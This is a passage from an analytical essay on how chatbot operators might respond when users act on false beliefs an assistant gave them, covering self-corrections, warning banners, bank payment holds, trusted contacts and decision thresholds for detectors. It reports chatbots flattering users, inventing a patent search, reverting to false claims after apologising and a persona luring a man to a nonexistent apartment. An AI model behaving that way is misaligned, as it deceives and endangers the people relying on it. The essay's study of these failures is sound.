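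Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested who should correct a chatbot's false claim. They recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and favorite dishes. Drew then made a false health claim, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a third of the participants received a correction from Drew, a third from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a web page.

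Belief in the claim fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the three groups. Participants trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself (5.6 out of 7) than after either of the other corrections (4.8). Among participants whom Drew corrected, those who had disclosed more about themselves changed their minds more, but this link was absent in the other two groups.

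The study had no group without a correction, and with about 40 people in each group it could have missed a moderate difference. More importantly, the researchers scripted Drew's correction, so Drew could not go back to praising spinach afterward. ChatGPT did something like that to Small after its apology in the car. An operator could get both advantages by having a separate model write the correction and showing it in the existing chat as the assistant's own admission of error.

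Sen and Lee treat the preserved trust as a benefit, which it is for a small mistake about spinach but less clearly for Oscar. If he concludes that an assistant honest enough to admit one error must be right about everything else, the retraction could strengthen his confidence in the coating. The assistant should therefore explain in its message that without the simulation, nothing it has told him supports the 40 percent figure.

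### Warning banners, gambling pop-ups and scam warnings

Showing everyone the same warning would spare a company from judging when to intervene, but it may not change users' minds. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a permanent banner stating that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. These people trusted the chatbot slightly less and found it slightly less objective, but the banner didn't reliably make them less convinced they were right or more willing to repair the relationship.

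The wording of a disclaimer may even reassure some readers. One participant in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) took a disclaimer as a sign that the AI knew its limits, and became more confident in what it had written. Banners at the top of the page had no more influence than having no disclaimer.

Online gambling has used the term "reality check" for years. Britain's Gambling Commission requires online casinos to offer a pop-up that shows how long a player's session has lasted and stays on the screen until the player acknowledges it. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) compared two messages shown after 1,000 consecutive games, using data from 1.6 million sessions. Of those who saw a plain message, 0.67 percent stopped playing, compared with 1.39 percent of those who saw a fuller one, which added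 that few people play so long and that the chance of winning doesn't rise with time.

The better wording doubled the effect, but more than 98% of players carried on. The study compared two periods and didn't assign the messages at random, so something else may have changed in between. It is still one of the few sources on what people do when a product they are absorbed in interrupts them, and the gamblers were in a similar situation to someone deep in a ten-hour chat. The nearest equivalent is ChatGPT's suggestions to take a break during very long sessions. On this evidence, they would stop few people, though a retraction, unlike a pop-up about time, would address the user's particular belief.

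Scam warnings are closer to Oscar's case because they concern a payment that someone is about to make on false grounds. In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, Scheibe and colleagues (2014) warned people who had already fallen for telephone fraud about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a caller with telemarketing experience tried either that scam or a different one on them. Both kinds of warning made people less likely to accept outright. A warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals but became less effective over time, while a warning about a different scam did not.

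In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Users ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent websites, but in Chrome they ignored 70 percent of those about insecure connections. Insecure-connection warnings often appear on harmless sites, for instance when the owner has let a certificate expire, and these false alarms may be one reason people ignore them.

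These warnings faced fewer obstacles than an assistant's would. The browser had not spent three weeks endorsing the fraudulent site before warning the user about it, and the telephone victims had no relationship with the caller to protect. But the difference between the warnings should also apply to an assistant's, which adds to the case for sending Oscar a specific correction instead of showing everyone a banner.

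## Delay, refusal and contacting another person

Some users will read a specific correction and go ahead with their plans anyway. Suppose on day 8 the assistant admits to Helen, the school bookkeeper with the folding bicycle trailer, that it never searched the patent records. She answers that nobody else could have thought of her hinge. On day 9 she asks the assistant for a resignation letter, and on day 10 she owes a workshop $9,000, her entire savings.

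An operator that wants to do more than repeat the correction has five options, each of which imposes more on Helen than the one before. The assistant can decline to write the letter, ask her to wait, or end the conversation and start a new one. The operator can also have an employee read her chats or notify someone she knows.

### What each measure can achieve

Declining to write the resignation letter won't keep Helen in her job, because she can write two weeks' notice herself in about ten minutes. Once she has heard the correction, the decision is hers. The assistant has a better reason to decline if she asks for a pitch to investors stating that no similar patent exists, because people who never spoke to the assistant could lose money by relying on a claim it made up. It can write the rest of the pitch and explain why it left that sentence out. If it refuses outright, Helen may go to another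 company's chatbot, which has no record of the supposed patent search and so can't tell her that it never happened.

During a waiting period, the workshop may give Helen's slot to another customer, so the delay can set her back by more than ten minutes. The assistant also can't enforce the wait, and she could send the money tonight. Waiting helps only if she agrees to it and learns something in the meantime, so the assistant should suggest a task, such as asking the workshop for one more week and paying a patent attorney to search. If it keeps asking her to wait, she may stop mentioning the trailer, and the assistant would then have no sign that she is about to pay.

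Ending the conversation removes the earlier messages that make a chatbot likely to return to its old claims. It also takes away weeks of design notes or, for a user like Dennis Biesma, a companion. Helen would lose least from a restart that kept her drawings and the retraction but dropped the weeks of praise. An abrupt ending could also provoke the kind of action it is meant to prevent. The man NPR calls James spent $900 on a computer setup to rescue ChatGPT from OpenAI, and a user with that belief might take a closed chat as proof that OpenAI was silencing ChatGPT.

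Human review reduces Helen's privacy. A trained reader may be better than a classifier at telling a novelist from a woman about to empty her account, but the reader sees only the same text and can't know whether she visited an attorney last week. Experts also disagree about what to do next. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that OpenAI's panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed up to 29 percent of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

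The amount of reading is another obstacle. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 percent of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. Spending ten minutes on each person would take about 93,000 hours a week, the work of more than 2,300 full-time reviewers. Review also doesn't help Helen until it leads to a message or a call. Users who don't want strangers reading their plans may switch to a product without review.

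Notifying someone takes the most from Helen, because she can't undo it. If the operator tells her brother about the $9,000, he will know about it whatever she decides. But he could also help in a way that a message can't, by driving her to a shop where he has seen a similar trailer so she can look at the hinge. Afterwards, Helen may never confide in the assistant again, and other users who hear about it may not either.

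### A bank's duty to pay

Banks also see customers about to act on a false belief that someone else gave them, and have tried most of these measures. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) describes in detail what happened to one couple.

In February 2018 a fraudster who claimed to work for Britain's financial regulator convinced Robin and Fiona Philipp that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts". A detective visited them on 5 March and warned them that she believed they were being defrauded, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police. On 10 and 13 March Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch and told the bank to send £400,000 and then £300,000 to companies in the United Arab Emirates. The bank phoned her before each transfer, and she confirmed both.

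On 16 March the police contacted Barclays, which froze the account at once. Three days later Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000. When the bank refused, the couple phoned its fraud department and falsely claimed they would lose an urgent contract without the payment. They realized they had been defrauded only after the detective's third visit, on 26 March. By then they had lost £700,000, most of their life savings.

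The phone calls and the first police warning failed, but the freeze saved £250,000 and left time for the visit that convinced the Philipps. It worked because Barclays held the money and the Philipps could not bypass the freeze. A question like "Do you wish to proceed?" was useless because they had already decided how to answer.

Mrs Philipp sued, arguing that the bank should have refused the first two payments because it had reasonable grounds to believe she was being defrauded. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. It held that a bank must promptly carry out a payment its customer has authorized, regardless of whether the payment is wise or risky. The court also rejected her lawyers' argument that she had not really intended to pay criminals, because being deceived into forming an intention does not make the intention any less real.

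A soft paternalist can accept that answer. Mrs Philipp did choose to send the money, though she would have chosen differently if she had known the truth. That is a reason to tell her the truth, but it doesn't allow others to act as if she had made no choice.

Barclays could lawfully refuse the third payment because its standard terms let it decline payments that it reasonably thought were connected to fraud. The court stressed that this term allowed the bank to refuse but did not require it to. Without the term, Mrs Philipp might have been able to sue if the refusal had cost her money. An operator could put a similar right in its terms of use, but few people read those, and asking users directly in advance would be a more honest way to get their consent.

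The court also distinguished between what the bank knew and what the customer knew. If a bank has reliable information that the customer lacks, such as a tip from the police, it may be right to hold the payment until it has told her and checked that she still wants to go ahead. The large sums and unfamiliar foreign companies gave Barclays no such reason, because Mrs Philipp knew about them too. The court left the exact test open, but the distinction applies well to Helen's case. She knows that $9,000 is all she has, but until day 8 she didn't know that nobody had searched the patent records, which is the one thing the operator is specially placed to tell her. Once it has told her, it has no other information she lacks that would justify a stronger measure.

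### Delays and refunds in Britain

British banks have since gained more power to delay payments. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a payment provider may delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer and needs more time to make enquiries with the customer or someone else. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day and delay the payment no longer than necessary. DLA Piper's *Payment execution time limits* (2024) gives the maximum as 72 hours beyond the normal limit.

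A Treasury minister, quoted in EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, said the delay would give banks and police time to reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell". The rule doesn't let a bank hold a payment just because the customer is about to overpay for something.

Since October 2024, banks that fail to stop a fraud have also had to reimburse customers who were tricked into authorizing the payment, unless the customer was grossly negligent. The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* reports a limit of £85,000 and an optional deduction of up to £100. Frontier Economics (2026) describes the standard of caution customers must meet as taking notice of relevant warnings, reporting suspected scams promptly, answering requests for information and agreeing to a police report where the rules require one.

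In the scheme's first 18 months, banks rejected only 3 percent of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the scheme (PSR, 2026). Victims got back £316 million, or 88 percent of the money lost. Frontier Economics, which reviewed the policy independently, estimated that it had cut losses by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000 (cited in PSR, 2026). The power to delay payments took effect in the same month as the refunds, so their effects are hard to separate, but the banks that had seen the most fraud improved the most.

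An operator faces no comparable bill when its assistant makes up a patent search. A refund rule would give it a strong reason to look for such cases. But it might also lead the operator to have its assistant object to every large purchase, because the rule would penalize missed cases but not false alarms.

The refunds would not have covered the Philipps' transfers. Which?'s *One year of the bank transfer fraud scheme* lists payments to accounts abroad and disputes with legitimate businesses among the exclusions. Helen's workshop is a legitimate business, and no one has defrauded her if it makes her a good mold for a trailer she can't sell.

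### Holds and trusted contacts at American brokers

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for brokerage firms. Two of these rules, in effect since February 2018, work together, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-02*. Rule 4512 requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact from each individual customer, whatever their age. The contact has no authority over the account. Rule 2165 allows a firm to temporarily hold a payment or trade when it reasonably believes someone is financially exploiting an older or impaired customer.

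FINRA wants to add a shorter delay, which it calls a "speed bump", for everyone else. It first suggested five business days, then doubled that to ten in the version it filed with the federal securities regulator in August (FINRA, 2026).

| | UK payment delay | FINRA Rule 2165 | Proposed FINRA Rule 2166 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Payers of any age | People aged 65 or over, and adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests | Any adult customer |
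| What the firm needs | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone else | A reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the customer | A reasonable belief that someone is defrauding the customer |
| Longest delay, unless an authority extends it | 72 hours beyond the normal limit | 55 business days | 10 business days |

Rule 2165 requires a firm to tell the customer and the trusted contact about a hold within two business days. The firm can't block payments that aren't suspicious, such as a regular mortgage installment. It can extend the hold past 25 business days only if it has reported the case to an authority. FINRA has asked to raise the limit to 145 business days for cases where the authorities are slow to respond.

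Most of the evidence that holds are effective comes from individual cases. A 2020 review by FINRA lists holds that saved one customer $200,000 from a scam about a CIA lawsuit, another $60,000 from a romance scam and a third $50,000 from a brother-in-law, but it doesn't report how often holds succeed. Of the firms that had used holds, 53 percent had at least one case they couldn't resolve within 25 business days. One common reason was that the customer did not believe anyone was exploiting them, so a false belief can persist even after five weeks without the money.

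Nobody seems to know how often holds delay legitimate payments. FINRA acknowledges that customers can miss investment opportunities or resent the interference, but writes that it is "unable to gauge" the size of these effects. As of 2020, it had found no reported customer complaints about holds, although firms only had to report complaints that met certain criteria. The American Securities Association objects to "months-long freezes" for customers who have done everything right, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026).

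FINRA also declined to allow holds for customers who show signs of mental decline but not of exploitation. Some people it consulted doubted that brokers could judge this, and others feared for customers' autonomy. An assistant that tries to detect mania from someone's enthusiasm about a business has the same difficulty judging this, and it can't rely on a branch employee who has met the customer.

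FINRA intends the speed bump to give firms time to talk to the customer "away from perpetrator influence". When the false belief came from an assistant, the influence is the conversation with that assistant. If Helen waits ten days but discusses trailers in the same chat every evening, the delay does not take her away from that influence.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Barclays can stop a payment by refusing to send it, at least until the customer finds another way to move the money. An assistant that refuses to explain how to raise a transfer limit has less control, because Helen can find the answer in her banking app. If the assistant had permission to make payments for her, its refusal would be more like the bank's, but she could still log in and pay the workshop herself.

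A bank can also check its suspicion against facts. Britain's Confirmation of Payee service compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, and the police may already know about the account. Helen's payment would pass every such check because the workshop exists and is honest, but neither a bank nor an assistant can look up whether people will buy her trailer. Her case also lacks the one thing that all three delay rules require, a dishonest third party.

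The operator knows more than the bank did about what misled the customer. The Philipps lied to Barclays staff, who had to guess what story the couple had heard and from whom. Helen's operator has the message about the patent search and knows that no search took place. This helps it write a good correction, but it cannot hold her money, so delay and refusal are much less useful for an assistant than for a bank. Using a trusted contact suits an assistant better, since a brother can visit whether or not the operator controls the account.

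### How OpenAI's Trusted Contact works

OpenAI has built a version of this for users at risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 7 May and describes these steps:

1. An adult user names one other adult in the settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week for the feature to become active.
3. Automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. When they detect it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and offers some ways to start a conversation with that person first.
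4. A small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers think there may be a serious concern, ChatGPT sends the contact a short email, text message or app notification. The contact learns that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, and gets a request to check in and a link to expert guidance. The notification contains no chat details or transcripts.

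The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always reflect exactly what someone is going through.

The feature depends on users setting it up before they need it. In a 2024 survey that FINRA cites, 42 percent of investors had named a trusted contact, although brokers must try to get one from every individual customer. Of those who hadn't, 81 percent couldn't recall anyone asking them, and 49 percent were willing to name one. OpenAI would probably reach more people by asking each user once than by leaving the option in a settings menu.

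### Extending it to spending and travel

The main argument for extending Trusted Contact is that ruin can come before thoughts of suicide. Biesma attempted suicide after he had given up his clients and run up debts, and Allan Brooks had suicidal thoughts after his discovery collapsed. A system triggered only by talk of self-harm would have missed the weeks when both men were excited and someone could still have prevented much of the damage. People about to make a costly mistake are often happy, so a crisis line has nothing to offer them, but a sister who asks to see the business plan might help.

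An extension could also keep most of the existing safeguards. The user would choose the contact and agree to the notification beforehand, and a person would review each case. The message could be as brief as "Helen asked us to let you know if she was about to make a very large payment. Please talk to her about it."

Almost everyone who receives a message about self-harm wants the user to be safe, but people disagree about whether a friend should leave her job, and the contact may have something to gain from her decision. A husband who depends on his wife's salary, for example, is unlikely to be neutral about her resignation. FINRA allows firms to place a hold without telling the trusted contact if they suspect that person of exploiting the customer. An operator with only the user's account would find that much harder to judge.

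A short notification such as "Please check in" is enough when the worry is self-harm, because the contact can ask how the user is feeling. But if Helen's brother learns only that she is planning a large payment, he can't tell whether the plan is foolish. If the operator also mentions the patent search, he can help, but the operator has disclosed part of her private conversation. Even an informed contact may not be able to help. Biesma's wife knew about the app, and when she tried to limit how much he talked about it, he only felt betrayed.

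I think the case for an extension is good when the assistant has invented the reason for the plan and weak when the plan is a business venture. Helen's brother would have to judge whether a trailer will sell, and he may be no better at that than she is. But when a chatbot persona has invited a man to its apartment, the apartment doesn't exist, so intervening can't block a sound plan. The operator should first tell him that he is talking to a computer program. If he has a cognitive impairment, as Thongbue Wongbandue did, and starts packing anyway, a message to a relative he has chosen in advance could reach someone able to stop him from leaving.

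## Setting the threshold

An operator with a phone number for one of Thongbue Wongbandue's relatives would still have had to decide how sure to be before calling. Waiting for certainty will usually mean acting too late, but acting on every suspicion will alarm many families for nothing. Doctors have a similar problem when they suspect a disease they can't confirm and the treatment would harm a healthy patient. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out how probable the disease must be before treatment is the better choice.

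### A rule borrowed from medicine

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the basic reasoning. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the probability of disease is p, the expected benefit of treatment is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger than the harm when p is greater than H / (H + B).

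An assistant's operator can use the same rule with four quantities:

- p is the probability that the user is about to act on a false belief.
- L is the loss the user would suffer, on average, by acting on it.
- e is the chance that the intervention prevents the loss.
- c is the cost of a false alarm.

The benefit of intervening in a real case is then eL, so the operator should intervene when

p > c / (c + eL).

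Take the man who is about to sign a café lease because an assistant told him that a tram stop was coming, and let L be 10,000 euros. The assistant could ask him how he knows about the tram stop. Suppose this question causes 5 euros' worth of annoyance if the stop is real, and prevents the loss one time in ten if it isn't. The threshold for asking is then 5 / (5 + 1,000), or about 0.5 percent. Calling a relative would embarrass him and expose his private plans, so suppose a false alarm does 500 euros' worth of harm, but the call prevents the loss four times in ten. The threshold for calling is then 500 / (500 + 4,000), or about 11 percent.

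Each intervention therefore has its own threshold. A 3 percent chance that the user is acting on a false belief is enough for the assistant to ask him the question, but too low for anyone to call his sister.

Above 11 percent, the call is better than silence, but the question may be better still. At 12 percent, the call gains 40 euros on average and the question gains about 116. If the operator can do only one of the two, the call becomes the better choice at about 14 percent.

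L must be the average loss among everyone who acts on the false belief, including owners whose cafés do well without a tram. If one owner in five would lose 50,000 euros and the others nothing, L is 10,000 euros. An operator could instead count only the owners who would lose money as real cases, but then it must set L at 50,000 euros and divide p by five. Using the smaller p with the smaller L would count the chance of failure twice, a kind of mistake that Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about.

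Pauker and Kassirer also considered doctors who can order a test first. The doctor does nothing if the disease is improbable enough, treats at once if it is probable enough, and in between tests and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

An assistant can use the question as the test. Suppose that 80 percent of users with a false belief give an answer with no support from outside the chat, and that 10 percent of users with sound plans do. If the initial probability that the café owner has a false belief is 5 percent, an unsupported answer raises it to about 30 percent, which is enough to justify a call, and a supported answer lowers it to about 1 percent. Ignoring the small burden of asking, his answer can change the decision about the call if the initial probability is between about 1.5 and 36 percent.

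Software designers have long used similar reasoning. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* uses a scheduling program called LookOut to discuss when programs should offer automated help. Course slides by Mutlu summarize Horvitz's analysis as a choice between acting, asking and waiting, divided by two threshold probabilities.

### What rarity does to a good detector

When a detector flags a conversation, the best estimate of p is the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are real cases. Precision depends on the base rate and on specificity, the share of ordinary conversations that the detector does not flag. A detector with 99 percent specificity wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary conversations.

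Sharma and colleagues found that a distorted view of reality had led to belief or action in 0.048 percent of Claude conversations. At that base rate, a million conversations would include 480 real cases, and a detector with 80 percent sensitivity would flag 384 of them.

| | False alarms per million conversations | Precision | Ask the question? (needs 0.5%) | Call a relative? (needs 11%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
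| No detector, intervene every time | 999,520 | 0.048% | No | No |
| 99% specificity | about 10,000 | 3.7% | Yes | No |
| 99.9% specificity | about 1,000 | 28% | Yes | Yes |

Both detectors are accurate by ordinary standards, but 96 out of 100 alarms from one of them are false. At this base rate and sensitivity, the question is worthwhile if specificity is at least about 92 percent, while the call requires about 99.7 percent.

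A detector's published precision can mislead operators if real cases are rarer on their service than in the test sample. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a language model that flags suicide risk and self-harm in conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the model's results and found six real cases. The model had flagged all six and five others, so its specificity was 99.2 percent and its precision 54.5 percent. If only 0.048 percent of conversations were real cases, instead of 1 percent, the same error rates would give a precision of about 5 percent. Six cases are also too few to establish the model's sensitivity, which could be as low as 54 percent.

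An operator can usually raise specificity by accepting more misses. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong et al., 2025) compared filters for mental health crises on 1,800 simulated messages. The filter from Verily, a health company, had 99.0 percent sensitivity and 99.2 percent specificity. An OpenAI moderation model reached 99.9 percent specificity but caught only 42 percent of the crises. At the 0.048 percent base rate, Verily's filter would have a precision of about 6 percent and OpenAI's about 16 percent, so only OpenAI's would be precise enough to justify a call.

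On 794 messages from another dataset, the specificity of Verily's filter fell to 86 percent and that of OpenAI's to 90 percent. At those rates, precision would be below 0.5 percent for both, too low to justify even asking the question. Specificity probably fell because the harmless messages were different. Those in Verily's dataset concerned things like appointments and insurance, whereas those in the other set came from material about suicide and self-harm. A detector of risky plans could likewise do well on a test whose harmless messages are mostly recipes, then wrongly flag screenplays.

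OpenAI accepts false alarms in its monitoring for mental health emergencies. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives", where recall means sensitivity. This is reasonable when a flag leads to a gentler reply, but it would be much less so if every flag led to a phone call.

### Costs that the simple rule leaves out

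Few people could put a price on a loss such as the end of a marriage. But the threshold depends only on the ratio of c to eL, so an operator can instead ask how many false alarms it would accept for each real case it flags. In the café example, it would accept 200 unnecessary questions or eight unnecessary calls. People can discuss whether eight alarmed families are too many for one real case in which the call has a 40% chance of working. If the user's life is at stake, L is so large that even a call makes sense when the probability of a real case is low.

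The 5 euros assigned to a question cover only the annoyance it causes. Some people with sound plans may also give up because the assistant sounded doubtful, and Levitt found that undecided people who made an important change were happier for it on average. If a sound plan is worth 20,000 euros to its owner and one person in a hundred abandons it after the question, c rises by 200 euros and the threshold for asking rises from 0.5 to 17 percent.

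At a precision of 3.7 percent, asking the question is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs less than about 38 euros. If plans are worth 20,000 euros, the question must lead fewer than one in 600 owners of sound plans to give them up. Nobody knows the true share, but it is probably smaller for a plain retraction than for a question that expresses doubt.

An intervention can also harm the people it is meant to help. A user may stop speaking to the sister who called, or hide the plan from everyone, as the Philipps hid theirs from their bank. If the average harm in a real case is h, the benefit shrinks from eL to eL − h, and the threshold becomes c / (c + eL − h). If h is 1,500 euros, the call's threshold rises from 11 to 17 percent. If h exceeds the 4,000 euros the call saves on average, the operator should not make the call even when it is certain the belief is false.

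### Warnings that lose their effect

The rule treats every warning as if it were the first, but people respond less when they receive many. Hospitals have long seen this with prescribing software, which warns doctors about drugs that may interact and lets them override the warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined earlier studies and found that doctors overrode 79.8 percent of these alerts. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) puts the figure at 90 percent, even though hospitals had adjusted some of the systems to produce far fewer alerts.

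Many of these overrides are correct. In the studies that Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewers judged 29 to 100 percent of overrides appropriate, for example because the patient had already tolerated the drug. An operator therefore can't judge a warning's quality by how often users ignore it. The danger is that doctors get into the habit of overriding alerts and dismiss important ones too.

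Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied what might cause alert fatigue, using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine. They were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The researchers found no decline over time in responses to newly introduced reminders, so the number of reminders and their repetition seem to matter more than familiarity.

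If each unnecessary question made the next one 30 percent less effective, the threshold for questioning the café owner would rise from 0.5 percent to 1.4 percent after three unnecessary questions and to 15 percent after ten. Clinicians' responses to reminders are only a rough guide to how chatbot users would respond, but the calculation shows why c should include how much a false alarm weakens later warnings.

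*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 45 chatbot users installed a browser extension that had a second AI model check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude. During the week when the warnings were visible, the model flagged 43.9 percent of replies. Users rated about a third of the warnings unhelpful. That share was 58 percent for warnings about a chatbot presenting itself as human-like, but 20 percent for warnings about overconfidence. Users asked for sources or challenged the chatbot after 10.8 percent of flagged replies, compared with 8.7 percent in the week when the flags were hidden, a difference that could be due to chance.

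Most participants still found the number of warnings about right, though they had used the tool for only a week and were paid to rate the warnings. But some took the label "No issues detected" as a sign that a reply was correct, and one wrote that it "makes me trust the information more." Participants also reported seeking other viewpoints less often while the warnings were on. In the illustration above, the detector misses 96 of the 480 real cases per million conversations. If the lack of a warning makes those 96 people more confident in their plans, the operator has to subtract that harm from the benefit of the warnings the detector gives.

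### Errors that fall on some groups

A detector's overall precision can seem acceptable even if it works badly for some users. Suppose a detector has 99.9 percent specificity for most users but only 99 percent for the tenth who write in a second language, with the same sensitivity and base rate for both groups. Overall, about 17 percent of its flags are correct, which seems high enough to justify calling relatives. But only 3.7 percent of flags are correct for second-language writers, and more than half of all false alarms come from this group, even though it accounts for only a tenth of conversations.

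Precision is likely to differ between groups of users. Nelson and colleagues' simulated messages were all in English, and Stamatis and colleagues caution that researchers' test sets may miss the variety of language and culture in real use. One Ash user had invented a private code of shapes and colors for self-harm, and the safety classifier didn't flag later messages written only in that code. An operator should therefore measure precision separately for each large group and check each result against the threshold.

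Base rates also differ by subject. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in around 0.6 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. At that base rate, the detector with 99 percent specificity has a precision of about 33 percent rather than 3.7 percent. It makes sense for an operator to consider the subject of a conversation. But if it also considered a user's religion or nationality, some people would face more intrusion on the same evidence because of what others in their group had done.

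### Who should set the values

An operator can measure some of the quantities in the rule, such as how often a question prevents a loss. Setting c and L also requires judging how bad an interruption is and how much a lost job matters. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where the values that clinicians and patients use determine the threshold for treatment.

The developer has the data and can adjust the numbers quickly, but it has a stake in them. It may lose subscriptions if it annoys users, while only the user bears the loss from a bad lease, so it is likely to give c too much weight and L too little. The developer also decides which losses count. OpenAI, for example, gives no weight to a user's savings in its safety summaries.

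A regulator could set minimum values for every company, so that none gains customers by having its assistant stay silent. But it would have to use one figure for millions of people, and losing 10,000 euros would ruin some and barely inconvenience others. A refund rule like the one for British banks would reflect each person's actual loss, but it would not penalize companies for false alarms.

The user knows best how bad an interruption or a failed plan would be for them. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for this in medicine by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight for how much the patient minds it. If a user minds questions twice as much as other people, c would be 10 euros and the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 1 percent. Users seem to want such control. The extension in Elangovan and colleagues' trial had a five-step sensitivity setting, and 11 of the 45 participants still asked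 for more control, such as over how often warnings appeared. But someone in a delusional spiral may be certain that they would lose nothing, and users can't decide how much a loss matters to someone else, such as the roommate who would have to cover the rent.

It is probably best for users, a regulator and the developer to share the job. Users could set c in advance, within limits, because they are the ones interrupted. A regulator could set a minimum for L, particularly for losses that fall on other people, and require companies to publish their thresholds. The developer would supply the measurements and sensible defaults.

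### Changing the numbers tenfold

The 5 euros, the 500 and the 10,000 are invented, but an operator that refuses to choose numbers still has a threshold. If it never calls anyone's relatives, it is acting as if no probability could be high enough to justify a call. It is more useful to vary the numbers widely and see which conclusions still hold.

| | Original threshold | c ten times higher | c ten times lower |
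|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| Call to a relative | 11% | 56% | 1.2% |

Dividing L or e by ten has the same effect as multiplying c by ten. Intervening without a detector remains a mistake in every case, but only narrowly for the question at its lowest c, where the base rate of 0.048 percent is just below the threshold of 0.05 percent. The question remains worthwhile at 99.9 percent specificity, where precision is 28 percent. The call still needs more evidence than the question if only one of their thresholds changes.

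The other conclusions are sensitive to the value of c. At 99 percent specificity, the question is no longer worthwhile if c is ten times higher, because 3.7 percent is below 4.8 percent. Whether the call is worthwhile changes at both levels of specificity, depending on whether c rises or falls.

The base rate is just as uncertain, and it may well be too high, because many of the cases behind the 0.048 percent involved no costly step. If it is ten times lower, precision falls to 0.4 percent at 99 percent specificity and to 3.7 percent at 99.9 percent. The question then meets its original threshold only with the 99.9 percent detector, and the call doesn't meet its threshold with either. Decision curve analysis makes this kind of check more systematic by comparing detectors over a range of thresholds.

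An operator can make the decision to call much less fragile by asking the question first. Under the earlier guesses about how people answer, a flag at 99.9 percent specificity followed by an unsupported answer raises the probability from 28 to about 75 percent, above even the 56 percent threshold. With a base rate ten times lower, it would still be about 24 percent, above the original 11 percent threshold. These figures assume that people who mistakenly set off the detector don't also tend to give unsupported answers. That is more plausible than assuming that two detectors make independent mistakes, because the answer can contain information that the transcript didn't. For example, a screenwriter whose scene about an emptied savings account set off the detector can reply that it is for a film.

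## Validating a threshold

The screenwriter's reply would show the operator that its detector had made a mistake. Most users won't give such an explanation, and the operator can only guess the detector's precision until it knows which flags were correct. Statisticians call the correct answers used to check a detector the ground truth. A laboratory can check a quick test for an infection by growing the bacteria. No comparable check exists for Helen's bicycle trailer, so the operator first has to decide what would have justified interrupting her.

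### What counts as a real case

An operator could check whether users later regret the step, lose money, or abandon the belief behind it, or whether an independent panel finds that the belief had no support. These measures often give conflicting results.

| | Regrets it | Loses money | Abandons the belief | Panel finds no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen pays $9,000 for the mold, then finds the same trailer in a shop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
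| A woman moves to another city to escape a conspiracy that a chatbot confirmed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The café owner learns that no tram stop is coming, but his café does well | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A founder with three signed customers starts a firm, and it fails | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | No |

Regret is least useful for validating a threshold when the false belief is strongest. The woman who moved has no regret because she still thinks she escaped, and most people in Anthropic's data who had acted on a false belief expressed no regret either.

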